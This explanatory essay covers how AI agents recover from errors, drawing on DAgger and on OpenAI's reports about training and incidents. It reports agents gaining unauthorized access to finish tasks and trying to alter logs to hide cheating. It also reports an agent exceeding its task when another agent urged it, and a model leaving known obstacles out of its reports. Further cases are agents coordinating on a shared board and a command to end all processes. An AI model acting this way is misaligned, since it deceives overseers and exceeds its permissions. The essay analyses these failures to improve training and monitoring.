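Results from the recovery benchmarks are less encouraging for agents that work alone. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol in *SecondChance* and GPT-5.5 in *CUA-Recovery* each failed to recover from most errors, although many of the *SecondChance* errors had no known fix. If these models had the training that OpenAI describes for its reasoning models, that training has not made recovery reliable.

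Long runs can cause problems even when nothing has gone wrong. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. A limit the user set in the first message may be hundreds of turns back when it matters, and a model trained mostly on short runs has had little practice with such long histories. After OpenAI trained the long-running model to remember instructions, the model stayed aligned for longer.

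OpenAI also concluded that a useful test should match both the kind and the length of runs that occur in real use. The same requirement motivates DAgger's approach to training. OpenAI turned failures from internal use into new tests, and reports that improving the model on these tests made it safer when it returned to use. The procedure resembles DAgger in that the situations come from the learner's own runs. OpenAI gives no figures for the improvement.

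### What a sandbox leaves out

Developers usually train agents in *sandboxes*, isolated computers that limit what the agent can affect. The states an agent visits depend on its environment as well as its policy, so in a sandbox it may encounter the results of its own mistakes but not the situations it will face in use.

Recent safety measures may have widened this gap. In September 2026, a configuration error gave a research model at OpenAI limited internet access during training, and the company paused training of its most capable models. According to The Insider's report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, training resumed on October 1 with the models cut off from the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, also lists sandboxing as the safeguard for the research stage.

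OpenAI had planned to give some high-risk training tasks a stored copy of internet content instead of live access. An agent can practice reading web pages with such a copy, but the pages don't change when the agent does something wrong. A real website might accept a mistaken order or send a message to a customer, and recovery from mistakes like these is the hardest to practice safely.

A model's behavior also depends on the instructions and software around it. OpenAI ran the July tests with simpler system prompts (standing instructions to the model) than its products use. In later experiments, which the company calls preliminary, using the product's own prompt and software cut the rate at which agents compromised outside systems to less than 1% of its earlier level. The difference between testing and use made the product safer in this case, but it also shows that good or bad behavior in one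 setting is weak evidence about behavior in another.

Training also differs from real use in the consequences of irreversible mistakes. In the DAgger analysis, such a mistake has a high μ, and labels collected afterwards don't help. Reinforcement learning can discourage it only if the final score reflects the damage. Suppose an agent fixes a bug but deletes an unrelated database on the way. If the tests only check the bug, the run still gets full marks. If they also check the database, the lowest possible score is 0, the same as for an ordinary failed fix. Engineers reset the sandbox after the run, but in a real company the deletion might do far more damage than the bug.

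OpenAI describes a case of this kind from internal use. The long-running model had started many file searches that got stuck, and none of its commands would finish. It then issued a command to end every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out before it could run. OpenAI rated the case low severity, but it shows how an attempt at recovery can be more dangerous than the original problem.

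Astra seems to be more careful than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI reports that Astra caused unintended outcomes 89% less often on an internal test of computer use, which covers mistakes such as deleting data or exposing confidential information. This reduction is relative, so if Sol had caused such outcomes in half of the tests, Astra would still have caused them in 5.5%.

When damage can't be undone, the best remaining action is usually to stop and tell someone. OpenAI plans to train models to be more honest about their actions and failures, but at least one later release got worse in this respect. According to OpenAI's system card for the two GPT-6.2 models, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing their work.

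### Reaching the goal by an unauthorized route

An outcome reward gives a program that passes its tests the same score whether the agent wrote it or copied it from somewhere it was not supposed to access. Training on this reward can therefore make an agent better at overcoming setbacks while making its conduct worse.

OpenAI found examples of this in its own training. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a positive reward. Another had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the website offered no way to set one. The agent searched its environment, gained more access than it was meant to have and changed the timestamp directly, and it was also rewarded.

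Both agents got past an obstacle, which is what recovery training is supposed to teach. OpenAI reports that such probing was especially common when the expected tools were missing or broken. It became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI tries to repair faulty tasks but says the scale of training makes it hard to ensure that every task has a legitimate solution.

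In covariate shift, the training labels are correct but cover too few situations. Here, the training covered the situation but gave the wrong feedback. More training on the learner's own states would not fix this and would probably make it worse, because each success would reinforce the unauthorized behavior.

The July incident seems to have involved both problems. Agents that were supposed to work separately created a shared message board. OpenAI says the board took the models outside their normal training conditions, which is a shift in their states. The company also found rare cases in which training had already reinforced improvised communication between agents. It does not claim to know how much each factor contributed.

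### Why the agents did not give up

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved before. Agents with more time to reason were more likely to join the discussion.

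Some agents continued for days after finding the correct answer. They had read that the grader would also check how they found it, so they looked for ways to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version of the grader did not include the check, so the extra work gained them nothing.

A simple calculation shows why outcome rewards discourage stopping. Suppose an agent estimates that a task is broken with probability b, and that it would honestly solve a working version with probability q. A solution earns 1. If the agent continues honestly, it can expect to earn

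(1 − b)q.

An agent trained on an outcome reward gets no reward if it stops and reports that the task is broken. Continuing is therefore at least as good, no matter how unlikely success is.

Suppose the grader also gives a reward of 1 for correctly reporting a broken task. Stopping then earns b on average, so with q = 0.5 it becomes the better choice once b is above one third. But if an unauthorized route would earn full marks 60% of the time, taking it earns more on average than stopping until b exceeds 0.6. Rewarding agents for stopping is therefore not enough unless the grader also penalizes the unauthorized route.

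OpenAI is making both changes. It is extending graders that judge how an agent completed a task and also reward it for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It is also building training environments where agents must keep to their original task and permissions when they discover new tools, exposed passwords or other agents with persuasive suggestions.

Users often want shortcuts, and OpenAI says this makes the boundary hard to draw during training. Models may also learn to deceive these graders. In the July tests, some tried to alter their outputs or message logs so that they would not appear to have cheated. OpenAI found that none of the observed attempts to change tool-use records affected the logs its graders read.

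OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier that needed a rare combination of impossible tasks, long persistence and messages between agents. But California's attorney general has sued the company, alleging that the incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The allegations are unproven, but rewarding agents for taking unauthorized routes could cause problems even without all three conditions.

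### Training a model to return to safe behavior

Researchers have also trained models directly to recover from unsafe behavior. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that safety training mainly affected the first few tokens of a model's answers, and that models were likely to continue a harmful answer once they had begun it. They therefore trained models on examples that start with harmful text and then turn into a refusal, which made the models more likely to return to safe behavior. Later that year, in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Yiming Zhang and colleagues trained models to discard an unsafe partial answer and start again.

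The first method is much like Pomerleau's altered camera images. The engineers choose each bad start and supply the right response, so the examples cover only the bad starts they thought of. The right response is also easier to specify than in most agent tasks. A chatbot can just stop writing, but an agent that has already used someone else's password needs to stop using it, undo any changes if it can and report what happened.

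An agent trained to stay within its permissions may still exceed them, so it also needs practice in coming back within them. In July, one agent hesitated because its next step seemed to be outside its task, but it continued when another agent told it to go ahead. Other agents read the same message board and refused to take part. The models could evidently recognize the problem, but not reliably once other agents had begun to influence them.

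Monitoring can limit the damage from such failures but does not by itself teach recovery. The Insider describes Control Room, a system that OpenAI now uses to stop a model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A second model monitors each frontier model during training and can order it to stop. If the run ends there, the model never encounters the states that follow a violation, just as a robot learns nothing about recovery if its operator switches it off after every mistake. Engineers could save those states and have the model start from them in a secure sandbox, where it would practice stopping, repairing the damage and reporting the violation.

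OpenAI says that it trained Astra to respect safety restrictions more reliably, and its tests suggest an improvement. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that a model with no failures in these tests may still fail elsewhere, partly because models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. The comparison also doesn't show whether Astra corrected its behavior after a violation or just committed fewer violations.

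Outside researchers may soon be able to examine this more closely. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described plans for four outside organizations to work inside the company. According to ITPro, they can get access to training data and intermediate model versions. METR's two assessments will focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
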